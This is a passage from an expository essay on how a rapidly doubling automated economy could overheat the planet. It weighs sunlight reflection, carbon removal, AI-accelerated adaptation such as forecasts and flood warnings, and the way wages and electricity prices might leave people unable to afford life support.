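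A settlement could stockpile some of what it needed. LED lamps that run continuously last about six years, so a 50-year supply would require eight or nine sets. Residents would also have to store filters, pumps, seals, sensors and computer chips without knowing which would fail first. To last longer than 50 years, they would need either their own factories and mines or regular deliveries from the economy outside. Robots that could make spare parts would help, but they would need parts and materials too.

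## Cooling and repairing the climate

Few people would need sealed homes if someone could keep the outdoor air fit to live in. One approach is to reflect some sunlight back to space before it warms the ground. This is cheap and could cool the planet within a couple of years, but it leaves the pollution in place. Another approach is to remove what industry has put into the air, water and soil, which deals with the cause but takes far more energy.

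### Reflecting sunlight

The best-understood method is stratospheric aerosol injection, which imitates a large volcanic eruption. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere, the layer of air that begins about 8 km up near the poles and as high as 20 km up in the tropics. The gas turns into tiny droplets that scatter some sunlight back to space. The droplets last one to two years in the stratosphere, long enough for winds to spread them around the world, whereas rain washes them out of the lower air within weeks.

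The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put 15 to 18 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere. This cooled the planet's surface by up to about 0.3 °C, according to *Solar radiation modification* (2025), a briefing from the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences. The cooling faded within a few years, so aircraft used to cool the planet in the same way would have to keep releasing the gas.

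Nobody knows exactly how much cooling a given amount of sulphur dioxide would produce. In a comparison of five climate models, 20 million tonnes a year gave between 0.8 and 2 watts per square metre of cooling. The Royal Society also reports that 1 °C of cooling would take 8 to 16 million tonnes a year. That is about twice as much cooling per tonne as in the model comparison, if a watt of cooling changes the temperature as much as a watt of warming. Roberts (2026), in *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*, an interview with the head of the research group Reflective, also mentions a factor-of-two disagreement about the basic physics of the particles.

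Larger doses of sulphur dioxide cool the planet less per tonne. When aircraft release more gas, the droplets collide and merge. Bigger droplets reflect less light for their weight and fall sooner. In simulations described in *Direct Radiative Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosols on the Tropical Troposphere* (2025), a layer of droplets half the usual size needed half the sulphur to reach the same optical thickness. The Royal Society expects this loss of efficiency to become significant above 10 to 20 million tonnes a year. Waiting also raises the dose. *Kicking the Can Down the Road* (2024) finds that a programme starting in 2045 ends up using about 20 per cent more sulphur dioxide a year than one starting in 2035 with the same target temperature.

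Solid particles might cool the planet more per tonne than sulphur dioxide. *Efficient dispersal of submicron solid particles for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026) estimates that silica spheres would cancel 0.2 watts per square metre of forcing for each million tonnes a year, two to five times as much as sulphur dioxide in the five models. At that rate, ten million tonnes a year would cancel all the forcing that people add between 2020 and 2050 in a high-emission scenario. However, the Royal Society warns that scientists know very little about how new particles would interact with those already in the stratosphere.

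Recent estimates put the cost of each degree of cooling at a few tens of billions of dollars a year, including the development of the aircraft. That is less than a thousandth of the world's economic output. But each degree would take about 1,800 flights a day, compared with about 650 take-offs a day at Heathrow, London's main airport. At 15 tonnes per flight, the aircraft would carry roughly 10 million tonnes a year.

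Someone would first have to design the planes. Existing large aircraft can reach the stratosphere only at high latitudes, where the particles fall out sooner. They could be used to start a less efficient programme while engineers designed a better plane. The Boeing 787 took seven and a half years from project launch to first passenger flight, and a plane that carried heavy loads to 20 km would be a less familiar design. Building the planes would be easier. If each flew four times a day, 450 would be enough, and Airbus and Boeing together deliver more than twice that many airliners a year. But if waste heat doubled every year, a fleet designed at the usual pace and ordered only when the warming became obvious would arrive after the heat had become lethal.

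Other ways of reflecting sunlight are less developed. Ships could spray sea salt into low clouds to brighten them, but the Royal Society calculates that 1 °C of cooling might take 27,000 sprayers, each spraying 100 litres a minute day and night. Mirrors in space would cost an estimated $1 trillion to $20 trillion, which is prohibitive today but perhaps affordable for an economy with factories in orbit.

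### A race against doubling

Suppose a cooling programme offsets a constant 4 watts per square metre. That figure is generous, because even in the most favourable of the five models, reaching it would take 40 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, before allowing for diminishing returns. Suppose also that the forcing it must cancel comes from industry's waste heat and doubles every year.

Without the programme, 4 watts of heat would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. With it, the heat has to reach 8 watts before 4 are left over, and that takes one more doubling. The programme has therefore bought a year. In general, if C is the cooling and L is the forcing that people are trying to stay below:

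time gained = doubling time × log₂(1 + C/L)

| Eventual warming to avoid | Forcing that causes it (watts per square metre) | Time gained at yearly doubling | Time gained at 2.5% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 1.3 | 2 years | 56 years |
| 3 °C | 4 | 1 year | 28 years |
| 6 °C | 8 | 7 months | 16 years |
| 12 °C | 16 | 4 months | 9 years |

The oceans would delay the warming but would not lengthen the extra time the programme provides. The programme would give people decades to change course in a slow-growing economy, but it would postpone lethal heat by only about a season in an economy that doubled every year.

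If the cooling programme also doubles every year and starts by matching the heat, it keeps matching it and the planet doesn't warm. If it runs a year behind, it cancels only half the heat, because the heat has doubled in the meantime. The uncancelled half also doubles every year, so each temperature arrives one year later than it would have without cooling. A programme that ran only one month behind would cancel 94 per cent of the heat and delay each temperature by about four years. Growing the cooling as fast as industry would therefore work much better than a fixed programme, but only if people started early and hardly ever fell behind.

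Even a programme that never fell behind would reach a limit. Cancelling 40 watts of waste heat would mean keeping out about a sixth of the sunlight the planet absorbs, leaving less for crops and solar panels. Less than six years after waste heat passed 4 watts, it would exceed all the sunlight the Earth absorbs, and no amount of shade could offset it. Sulphur would probably fail long before then, because each doubling of the cooling would take more than twice as much gas.

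Greenhouse gases are easier to counter than growing waste heat. Each doubling of carbon dioxide in the air adds about the same forcing, 4 watts per square metre. Burning all the fossil fuels would add about 9 watts per square metre to today's forcing, and then there would be none left to burn. Cancelling that forcing would be an enormous but finite job, while waste heat would need more and more cancelling unless someone stopped its growth.

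### If the cooling stops

If aircraft stopped renewing the particles, the layer would thin within a couple of years and the hidden warming would return. The Royal Society expects at least half of it to come back within a decade and nearly all within two. Stopping a programme that hid only 0.4 °C of warming would make the planet warm faster than it has in recent decades.

The more warming the programme hides, the more dangerous it becomes to end the flights. If they ended while hiding 12 °C of warming, the planet would warm by at least 6 °C in ten years, more than 20 times the present rate. Ecosystems that might survive the same warming over centuries could collapse, and few countries could build shelters that quickly.

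If a strike or an accident grounded the fleet for some months and flights then resumed, the Royal Society wouldn't expect strong effects. A long interruption is the greater worry, and IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) gives war and financial collapse as possible causes. In an automated economy, people could also lose the income or the legal rights that kept the planes supplied, which could end the cooling even if every plane still worked.

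### Taking carbon dioxide back out

Carbon dioxide removal means taking the gas out of the air and storing it for a long time, in forests, soils, rocks or lasting products. *Current levels of CDR* (Smith, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) puts the present total at about 2.2 billion tonnes a year. That is about 5 per cent of annual emissions, according to Biochar Today's *The state of carbon dioxide removal researchers warn of widening climate gap*. Nearly all of the removal comes from planting and restoring forests, which need land that an expanding industry might also use.

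Newer methods include machines that filter carbon dioxide from air and charcoal that farmers mix into soil. They remove only about 2 million tonnes a year, though Net Zero Climate's *The State of Carbon Dioxide Removal* reports annual growth of around 40 per cent. To offset today's fossil emissions of 38.2 billion tonnes a year, they would have to grow about 19,000-fold. That would take 29 years at 40 per cent annual growth, or about 14 if removal doubled every year. If emissions also doubled every year, removal would never catch up, because it would stay at about one 19,000th of emissions. Present ambitions are far smaller. Carbon Brief's *Q&A* reports that total removal would have to reach 8.75 billion tonnes a year by 2050, four times today's amount, to help meet the 1.5 °C goal.

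Physics sets a minimum for the energy. Carbon dioxide makes up about 425 parts per million of the air, and the least work needed to separate a gas that thinly mixed is:

- per mole: gas constant × temperature × ln(1/0.000425) = 8.3 × 298 × 7.8 ≈ 19 kilojoules
- per tonne: 22,700 moles × 19 kilojoules ≈ 0.44 gigajoules, or 120 kilowatt-hours

Real machines push huge volumes of air through filters, then heat the filters to release the carbon dioxide. They use roughly 7 gigajoules (2,000 kilowatt-hours) per tonne, mostly as heat. Offsetting today's fossil emissions with them would take almost 9 terawatts, over two-fifths of all the energy people now use.

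This makes it inefficient to burn coal and clean up afterwards. Coal gives about 10 gigajoules of heat for each tonne of carbon dioxide it releases, so recapturing it would use about 70 per cent of the energy. For natural gas the share is about 40 per cent. A company with enough clean power to run the filters would usually do better to use that power in place of the coal. Removal makes more sense for past emissions, which it is too late to prevent.

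A very large economy would have enough energy to recapture even the carbon dioxide from burning all fossil fuels, which would be about 18 trillion tonnes. At 7 gigajoules a tonne, this would take about 200 years of the world's present energy use, or two years of energy use in an economy that used a hundred times as much. The carbon dioxide would also have to be stored. Compressed to a dense fluid, it would take up slightly more space than the water in Lake Baikal, the world's largest freshwater lake by volume.

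Removing carbon dioxide can do only a little against waste heat. Halving the amount in the air would let about 4 more watts per square metre escape to space, enough to cancel the heat from a hundred times today's energy use. A year of doubling energy use would use up that gain, and a second halving would leave too little carbon dioxide for most crops to grow properly.

### Damage that a cooler planet would still have

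Reflecting sunlight does not stop carbon dioxide from dissolving in seawater and making it more acidic, which harms corals and shellfish. It also changes the weather in ways that don't simply reverse the effects of warming. The Royal Society expects it to reduce average rainfall more than reaching the same temperature by cutting greenhouse gases would, and some regions could end up worse off. Particles released only near the equator, or in only one hemisphere, could shift the tropical rains that farmers depend on. Cooling could slow the thaw of frozen Arctic soil, but refreezing the soil would not recover the carbon and methane already released.

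Poisons in air, water and soil would also remain, and each needs its own treatment. They are usually hard to remove because they are so diluted. At one part per billion, a kilogram of a pollutant is spread through a million tonnes of water, enough to fill 400 Olympic swimming pools, and a filter has to treat all of it. The same filter at a factory's outlet would catch that kilogram in far less water. For most pollution, then, stopping a factory's discharge would be much cheaper than cleaning a lake afterwards, but people could do this only if they still had the power to make the factory comply.

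Cooling the climate would not restore farmland that people had lost to solar panels. They would have to buy it, win it in court or find their food elsewhere.

### What people have tried so far

Nobody has tested stratospheric cooling at close to the scale it would need. Since 2008 researchers have completed two outdoor experiments that released small amounts of particles, one in Russia and one in the UK, according to LatestLY's *Why Scientists Warn of Privately Funded Geoengineering*. Opposition from local and campaign groups led universities to cancel others. POST's *Governance of solar radiation modification research*, from the British parliament's science office, reports that a government-backed agency is funding five more small outdoor experiments. Such experiments release a tonne of material at most, whereas 1 °C of cooling would take about 10 million tonnes a year.

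Two companies are moving faster. Make Sunsets, based in California, has released 213 balloons of sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" for them, though the quantities are too small to affect the climate measurably. Stardust Solutions, an American-Israeli start-up, is developing its own reflective particles. It had raised $75 million by September 2026 and wants governments as customers, according to *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (Young, 2026). In March, IO+ reported that Stardust planned its first outdoor experiments for as early as April. Douglas MacMartin, a climate engineering researcher at Cornell University, thinks the company is moving far too quickly and has criticised its secrecy about the materials.

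International rules on climate engineering are few and weak. A 1977 treaty prohibits hostile changes to the environment but wouldn't cover cooling meant to reduce harm. In 2010, more than 190 countries agreed under the UN biodiversity treaty to hold off on climate engineering that might harm wildlife, except for small studies, until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The decision isn't binding, although C&EN's *Countries Agree To Ban Geoengineering* reported it as a ban, and the United States doesn't belong to the treaty. Attempts to get the UN's environment assembly to commission a scientific review failed in 2019 and 2024.

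Governments have recently become more wary. *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* (Church, 2026), an article by a campaigner against solar geoengineering, reports that the European Union's member states called in April for a moratorium on its use. In May, a UN Environment Programme paper concluded that the science doesn't support it as a viable climate solution, but also called for more research. Mexico announced a ban after Make Sunsets launched balloons there, and four American states had passed bans by late 2025. These restrictions may prevent a reckless start, but they also make it less likely that anyone will have a tested system ready if industry begins to double quickly.

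### Who pays and who sets the temperature

Countries benefit from a repaired climate whether or not they help pay for it, so each has a reason to leave carbon removal to others, just as companies have a reason not to fit pollution filters. Even if removal cost only $100 a tonne, offsetting today's fossil emissions would cost $3.8 trillion a year, too much for any one country to pay out of generosity.

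Stratospheric cooling is cheap enough that a large country might gain more from a degree of cooling than the whole programme costs, so it might go ahead without asking anyone. Contributors to the POST briefing worry that this could lead to conflict. *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026), from the Salata Institute, a climate institute at Harvard University, reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of the Earth's temperature. That seems plausible as long as strong states can ground a fleet they object to, because the flights would be easy to see and would have to continue for decades. The strong states themselves are harder to restrain, and Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governments and companies increasingly appear to pursue these technologies for strategic advantage.

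People may also want different temperatures. A country on the Persian Gulf has good reason to want a cooler planet, while farmers in northern Canada may prefer longer summers. In an automated economy, the owners of data centres might favour cold air because it makes computers cheaper to cool, and the owners of solar farms might oppose any dimming of sunlight because it would reduce their income. A state that wanted more warmth could release potent manufactured greenhouse gases to cancel someone else's cooling.

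Evidence might not settle such quarrels quickly. The Royal Society describes four simulations of Beijing's climate, all with the same emissions and the same cooling programme from 2035. They differ only in natural variations in the weather. In some, the city cools over the programme's first ten years, and in others it keeps warming. Leaders in a city that kept warming might conclude that the programme had failed or that a rival was using it against them, and scientists might need decades to establish whether they were right.

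## How much AI speeds up the work of adapting

Shelters, food factories and cooling aircraft take years to plan and build. Optimists expect AI to shorten that time, but it may help much more with some steps than others. The table breaks down a hypothetical project, a settlement of cooled homes with its own food factory, that would take ten years without AI.

| Step | Years | What AI could speed up | What would still take time |
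|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the need | 0.5 | running climate and weather models | gathering measurements |
| Design | 3 | drawings, calculations, choice of materials | agreeing on what residents want |
| Testing | 1 | simulations, choosing which tests to run | waiting for slow faults to appear |
| Permission | 1.5 | applications and safety reports | hearings, votes and lawsuits |
| Financing | 1 | cost estimates and paperwork | persuading someone to pay |
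| Manufacture | 1 | scheduling and quality checks | making tools and parts |
| Building | 2 | planning the site, directing workers | digging, lifting, letting concrete harden |
| Upkeep | as long as people live there | spotting faults early | making and fitting spare parts |

### The bottleneck formula

If AI removed the three years of design entirely, the settlement would be ready in seven years, so the project would go about 1.4 times as fast. Computer engineers know the general rule as Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

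overall speed-up = 1 ÷ [(1 − p) + p/s]

| Share of project time that AI speeds up | Speed-up if that share takes no time at all | Speed-up if it goes ten times as fast | Length of a ten-year project if it takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 1.1 | 9 years |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 7 years |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 | 5 years |
| 70% | 3.3 | 2.7 | 3 years |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 | 1 year |

Once AI can design ten times as fast as people, further improvement at design hardly helps. Progress then depends on whether AI can take over other steps.

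If industry doubled every year, people would have about three and a half years between noticing the waste heat and facing lethal temperatures. To finish the settlement in that time, they would have to cut its schedule by 65 per cent. Eliminating forecasting and design would still leave six and a half years of work, so everything from testing to building would also have to go almost twice as fast. An aircraft for cooling the climate might take seven and a half years, as the Boeing 787 did. Cutting that by 30 per cent would leave five and a quarter years, which is too slow. A 70 per cent cut would bring it down to two and a quarter, but AI would have to shorten most of the testing as well as the design.

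The formula assumes that each step starts only when the previous one ends. If a company seeks permission while its engineers are still working on the design, faster design may save no time. But good design can shorten later steps, for example by using parts that factories already make. Governments could also speed up permission by passing emergency laws, with or without AI.

### Better forecasts

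Forecasting is the step where researchers have measured AI's effect best. The Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025), a review from a group based at the University of Chicago, reports that one AI weather model can produce forecasts 80,000 times as fast as traditional methods. By the formula, that speedup would make a whole project only 1.05 times as fast if forecasting takes up 5 per cent of it. The accuracy of AI forecasts is more useful than their speed, and so is their low cost, which lets poor countries make their own.

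AI weather models have become very good at predicting extreme heat. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compared two AI models with the leading physics-based system across the world's land in 2022. Each system produces a set of forecasts, and a heat record counts as missed if it is hotter than every forecast in the set. In forecasts up to five days ahead, the physics-based system missed 39 to 45 per cent of records, while one AI model missed 9 to 17 per cent and the other 11 to 21 per cent. A standard statistical correction to the physics-based forecasts did as well as the AI models on this measure, but three days ahead it predicted nearly 40 per cent more record heat than occurred.

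Studies disagree about how well AI predicts extreme weather. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) describes one that found AI worse at predicting record heat, cold and wind, and another that found it slightly better at extreme heat and wind. Wessel and colleagues think the unfavourable results came from unfair comparisons. Many AI models give a single forecast close to the average of what might happen, which rarely reaches a record. This explanation is convincing for the weather of 2022. A planet that warmed by several degrees in a few years would be a much harder test, because the models learn from past weather.

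The improvement has been smaller for hurricanes. In their *Forecast Verification Report* (2026) for the US National Hurricane Center, Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues found that in the 2025 season a Google DeepMind model predicted the paths of Atlantic storms slightly better than the centre's own forecasters up to three days ahead. The forecasters' errors at one to three days had already fallen by about 75 per cent over two decades, nearly all of it without AI, since they first used AI models in daily work in 2025. Their predictions of the strength of Atlantic storms in 2025 were worse than the average of the previous five years, partly because so many storms strengthened suddenly. According to Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), the DeepMind model predicted storm strength about as well as the official forecasts in 2026 up to early September,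 but a method that blends several models did better than both.

Four days before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica in October 2025, the centre's forecast of its path was off by only 11 nautical miles (20 km), according to NOAA, the American weather and ocean agency. Four days is long enough to evacuate a coast but not to strengthen all its houses.

### What Indian farmers did with AI forecasts

The largest test of whether people act on AI forecasts took place in India in 2025. The agriculture ministry texted about 38 million farmers in 13 states how likely the monsoon was to begin in their area in each of the coming weeks. Farmers who plant too early can lose their seed if a dry spell follows the first rain, and those who plant too late get a shorter growing season.

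*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making* (Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues, 2026) compared AI forecasts with what a sensible farmer would already expect. In one region, the chance of the monsoon arriving in the last days of June and the first days of July, based on past records alone, is 9 per cent, because it has usually begun by then. A farmer who can see that it hasn't begun should put the chance at 42 per cent. On their own, the AI models did not reliably beat this reasoning for forecasts several weeks ahead, so the researchers combined two of them with rainfall history. In tests on 2000 to 2024, the combined forecast's errors were about 15 per cent smaller than the farmer's at one week ahead and somewhat smaller at four weeks.

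In 2025 the monsoon reached southern India early and then stopped moving north. The combined forecast predicted the pause three weeks ahead, and the Innovation Commission says farmers received no other warning of it. The programme cost about 2.7 cents per farmer, or roughly $1 million altogether.

It is less certain whether the messages changed what farmers did. IANS's *Govt deploys AI tools to improve crop productivity, farmer livelihoods* reports that in telephone surveys in two states, 31 to 52 per cent of farmers had adjusted their planting, mostly by changing when they prepared land and sowed. The surveys had no comparison group, and the callers worked for the government's own farm helpline, so some farmers may have credited the forecast with changes they would have made anyway. PxD's *Monsoon Onset Forecast Dissemination to Farmers in India* describes a randomised experiment with 2,058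 farmers in the state of Odisha and lists it as completed, but gives no results. About half the farmers received voice calls as well as texts and the rest received only texts, so the results would show the effect of adding calls, not the effect of the forecast itself.

Randomised trials of other forecasts give better evidence. *The value of forecasts*, by Burlig, Jina and colleagues, describes a trial in which each of 250 Indian villages received a monsoon forecast, insurance or neither. The forecast came from a German climate institute about 40 days before the rains. J-PAL, a research centre that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty policies, says the forecast would have been right about 73 per cent of the time over the past 50 years. Farmers planted more land and spent 34 per cent more before harvest if the forecast predicted a longer season than they had expected, and cut back if it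 predicted a shorter one. The Innovation Commission also reports a 7 per cent rise in food consumption.

Five of six randomised trials in one review found that farmers changed their behaviour after receiving forecasts. The sixth, in the Indian state of Maharashtra, found no change among farmers who received up to a hundred messages a month, which mixed weather with prices and crop advice.

*IMD Launches AI Monsoon Forecast Model* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports that India's weather agency launched its own AI monsoon forecasts in May 2026, covering 3,196 local districts. But the monsoon was late that year, and *When the rains miss 'Ashar'* (Saha, Prasanna and Ravikanth, 2026) describes small farmers who had little irrigation and poor local advice. When the rain is late, a farmer needs a pump to plant before it arrives.

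### Getting flood warnings to people

In Bihar, a flood-prone state in northern India, the hardest part of warning people was reaching them. Google had sent AI flood alerts to smartphones there since 2018, but a 2019 survey of flooded villages found that only about one person in five used a smartphone, according to J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India*. Researchers then ran a randomised trial in 319 communities with more than 3.6 million people. All the communities received Google's alerts, and in some a trained local volunteer also passed the warnings on.

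J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that in the trial's initial results, communities with volunteers were 28 per cent more likely to receive any flood alert. IDinsight's *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) reports a larger effect in 2023, with households with volunteers 71 per cent more likely to receive any alert and 83 per cent more likely to receive one before the water arrived. These households spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness, and the researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme saved $12 to $36 in medical costs during a severe flood season.

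Both groups had the same AI forecasts, so the difference between them came from the volunteers. A richer country could replace many volunteers with phones and sirens, but people would still need to trust the warnings. In 2023, households with volunteers were 91 per cent more likely to say they trusted the alerts completely.

Money can also arrive too late. *When Warnings Fall Short* (Shampa, Haque and colleagues, 2026) reports that funds meant to pay out when a forecast predicts disaster take seven to nine days to activate, while flash floods in Bangladesh develop within hours. Some people who received warnings also didn't act on them. GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people, has paid much faster by using AI flood forecasts to help decide when to pay and letting people enrol themselves. It registered 4,600 people, which it says would have taken a traditional field team a year.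 But its donors had already provided the money, so it didn't have to persuade anyone to pay once the water was rising.

### Testing what grows or wears out

AI could shorten design much more than it can shorten some kinds of testing. An AI system can study the DNA of thousands of wheat seedlings and suggest which ones to cross for heat resistance. The plants still have to grow, though breeders can speed up the early generations by growing wheat under lamps almost around the clock. Breeders then normally test a new variety in fields over several seasons, because one good year may be luck. But if the climate were warming by several degrees in a few years, the conditions in a field trial would already be out of date by harvest. Breeders would have to test in heated chambers and trust a forecast of future field conditions.

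With new materials, too, testing can take longer than discovery. In an automated laboratory, robots mix, heat and measure samples day and night while AI chooses what to try next. Such a laboratory might find a better air filter in weeks, but checking that a seal will last 20 years is slower. Engineers can speed up the ageing by heating the seal, but they then have to judge whether heat does the same damage as time. Designed proteins take time to scale up, since an enzyme that turns straw into sugar in a test tube also has to work in a vat the size of a house.

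Sealed habitats would probably need the longest tests. In Biosphere 2 the oxygen took 475 days to fall to a dangerous level, so a one-year trial could have missed the worst of it. Good simulations might have caught the oxygen loss sooner, since the microbes and concrete behind it both followed ordinary chemistry. But a simulation includes only the processes that a person or an AI system thought to put into it. People could save time by testing many habitats at once and moving into the ones that worked, though they would have to build them all first.

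### Ten times the output from human workers

Manufacture and building need hands, and for a while those hands would be human. Davidson and Hadshar of Forethought estimate that people could produce about ten times as much physical output if AI directed their work. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, so that AI could watch what they did and advise them as they did it. AI could also run factories better and coordinate the many trades on a building site. The estimate has three parts:

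| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More people doing manual work | about 2 times |
| Total | 12 times, rounded to 10 |

The first two figures come from comparing the best workers and firms with average ones. Studies suggest that the best manual workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average worker in the same firm, and that top firms are about three times as productive as average ones. The third figure assumes that office workers replaced by AI would take manual jobs.

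Tenfold is probably too high for the early years. The gains overlap, so multiplying them counts some of the improvement twice. Top firms, for example, are productive partly because they employ the best workers. They also own better machines, which advice alone can't supply. Doubling the number of builders won't double the number of houses if there aren't enough cranes, bricks or electricity. Davidson and Hadshar are uncertain about the size of each gain, and say the speed would depend on regulation and how readily people adapted. Some workers might refuse to have a machine supervise every movement.

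Even a true tenfold gain would not make each project ten times as fast. A country might build ten times as many shelters at once, but each could still take two years. The extra shelters would greatly help in housing eight billion people, but they would be of little use if the heat arrived after one year.

The gain would also happen only once. Suppose human workers and a fully automated industry each produce 1 unit a year, and AI direction suddenly raises the human workers' output to 10. If the automated industry's output doubles every year, it reaches 8 units after three years and 16 after four, overtaking the human workers after about three years and four months. The exact size of the gain makes little difference, because a threefold gain would keep the workers ahead for 1.6 years and a thirtyfold gain for 4.9.

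But automated industry would probably start much smaller. If it began at a thousandth of human output before the gain, it would need ten more years to catch up, or a little over 13 in all. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to direct human workers before robots can replace them, because directing workers requires no advance in robotics. Five years at ten times today's output would equal 50 years of production at the present rate. If people used even part of that output to build shelters and food factories, they could be well prepared before robots multiplied, but companies could earn more by building robot factories.

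### If people owned the robots

Optimists reply that people with capable AI would also own automated industry, so they wouldn't have to rely on human labour. Its output would double as fast as anyone else's, and protection could then grow along with the damage. The bottleneck formula would also give a more favourable result, because robots would shorten manufacturing and construction. They could keep making spare parts afterwards.

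People who own a small share of a fast-growing economy can eventually meet almost any fixed need, but the delay might be too long. If they owned 1 per cent of an industry that doubled yearly, they would have as much as the whole industry had 6.6 years earlier. When the economy used a hundred times today's energy, their share would be 20 terawatts, less than the 27 to 71 needed to feed everyone on indoor crops and bacteria. Two years later their share would be 80 terawatts, which is enough, but if the energy came from fusion or nuclear plants, the waste heat would by then be on course to warm the planet by about 12 °C.

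Spending on protection would also slow the growth of people's own industry. If they used half its output to build shelters, it would double about every two years instead of every year. After four years it would have grown fourfold, while everyone else's would have grown 16-fold. If they used only 5 per cent, it would have grown almost 14-fold, in line with Christiano's argument that modest spending on people costs little. All of this depends on people owning such industry and keeping it.

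Forecasting trials can't settle whether the optimists are right, because people also need physical protection, such as shelters. Better evidence would come from robot factories that made both more robots and equipment for people, such as air conditioners and water filters. If the stock of that equipment doubled as quickly as the number of robots, protection would be keeping up. Builders could also compare similar housing projects with and without AI, measuring the time from the decision to build until the first residents moved in. In a harder test, a government could order automated factories to switch from profitable goods to cooling equipment for a month, then count how many working units reached homes and how many the factories could still repair a year later using only parts they made themselves.

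## Whether people could pay for their own protection

Even if AI made shelters and food factories quick to build, people would still have to pay for them. Most adults now live on wages, their own or a relative's. Some also have income from capital, such as company shares, or from land and the minerals beneath it. Governments redistribute part of this income through taxes and benefits. If AI did most of the work, wages would probably shrink more than other kinds of income, and people would have to rely on what they owned or what governments gave them.

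### Wages when machines can do every job

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models wages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do everything people can do. It treats all work as small tasks that differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. In the model, machines become able to do harder and harder tasks over time.

Automation raises wages at first, because the economy becomes more productive and still needs people for the remaining tasks. Wages fall once too many workers are competing for too few tasks. Investment can delay the fall, since workers are more valuable when they have more machines to work with. But when machines can do everything, an extra worker is worth only as much as an extra machine, however much people save and invest.

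Korinek and Suh simulate one economy that reaches full automation in 20 years and another that reaches it in five. In the faster one, wages collapse after about three years. With the model's starting values, the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 units to 0.5, while output goes on to grow by 18 per cent a year. Wages can recover if some tasks stay hard to automate. In another simulation, they collapse early but start rising again around the ninth year. Society could also keep wages growing by reserving enough jobs for people, such as priest or judge.

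The main model leaves out land and minerals, and it treats power plants as machines that companies can build without limit. The outlook for wages is worse when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply that earns 10 per cent of all income. Wages peak after about ten years and eventually fall to 0.14 units, even though some tasks always remain for people. This version assumes technology otherwise stands still. If AI also sped up research, wages and every other kind of income would be higher.

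Restrepo (2025) is more optimistic in *We Won't be Missed*. He expects wages to settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a person. As computing power grows, workers' share of total income falls towards zero, but total wages stay at least as high as they were before AGI. He reasons that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If they earn more in the AI economy, they can't be worse off than before.

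The two results are compatible because Restrepo's comparison begins with an economy that has no computing resources, whereas Korinek and Suh begin with one full of machines that already make workers more productive. In their model, 0.5 units is also what people would earn if machines could do nothing. The wage that Restrepo's result guarantees is therefore much lower than a modern wage.

Restrepo accepts that the guarantee also fails if production needs scarce resources other than computing and human skill, because the AI-free zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He adds that wages and land rents together would still rise, which helps workers only if they own land. On a damaged planet, the zone would also need breathable air.

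### Whether anyone would hire people

Another argument for lasting wages comes from comparative advantage. A surgeon who types faster than her assistant still hires him, because an hour she spends typing is an hour away from surgery. Salib and Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI labour could become so valuable that AI systems would leave lower-value work to people, even if they could do it better.

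*Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* objects that the surgeon can't copy herself, while an AI system can. If a company wants some typing done, it can start another copy and leave the first one at work. A person then has to compete with the cost of running the second copy. By the essay's estimate, wages could fall to one ten-thousandth of the minimum wage if AI became as cheap a substitute for all human work as it already is for writing routine advertisements. People could in theory still have jobs at that wage, but in practice nobody would hire them, because explaining a task to a person would cost more than the work was worth.

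Salib and Goldstein are right that trade could continue after humans stop being better at particular tasks, but comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a wage that covers food. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht adds that an economy with no role for labour would require very specific conditions, and that the world could reach it only by passing through stages where workers still mattered. That gives people some time to save, but how much they could save depends on the cost of staying alive, which none of these models includes.

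### The price of a kilowatt

A worked example shows why this omission matters. Suppose an AI system that uses 20 watts, about as much as a human brain, earns one dollar an hour, and that chips have become so plentiful that electricity is the only real cost of running it. Companies would then bid up the price of electricity until it matched what they could earn from it:

- 20 watts for one hour = 0.02 kilowatt-hours
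- $1 ÷ 0.02 kilowatt-hours = $50 per kilowatt-hour
- 1 kilowatt for a year = 8,760 kilowatt-hours × $50 = $438,000

One kilowatt of life support would therefore cost about $438,000 a year. Growing a person's food indoors takes 4 to 11 kilowatts, so the food alone would cost $1.8 million to $4.8 million a year.

The price falls as AI labour becomes more abundant, because each hour of it earns less. But a person who does the same work as the AI can't charge more than the AI costs, so wages fall just as fast. Shareholders do much better. If the price of AI work drops tenfold because companies supply ten times as much, their total revenue stays the same. An investor who keeps the same fraction of the companies receives the same dividends, which now buy ten times as much electricity. The table assumes that a worker works 2,000 hours a year and a shareholder receives $20,000 in dividends.

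| Earnings from an hour of AI work | Electricity per kilowatt-hour | One kilowatt for a year | Worker's yearly wages | Power the wages buy | Power the dividends buy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $50 | $438,000 | $2,000 | 4.6 watts | 46 watts |
| 10 cents | $5 | $43,800 | $200 | 4.6 watts | 460 watts |
| 1 cent | 50 cents | $4,380 | $20 | 4.6 watts | 4.6 kilowatts |
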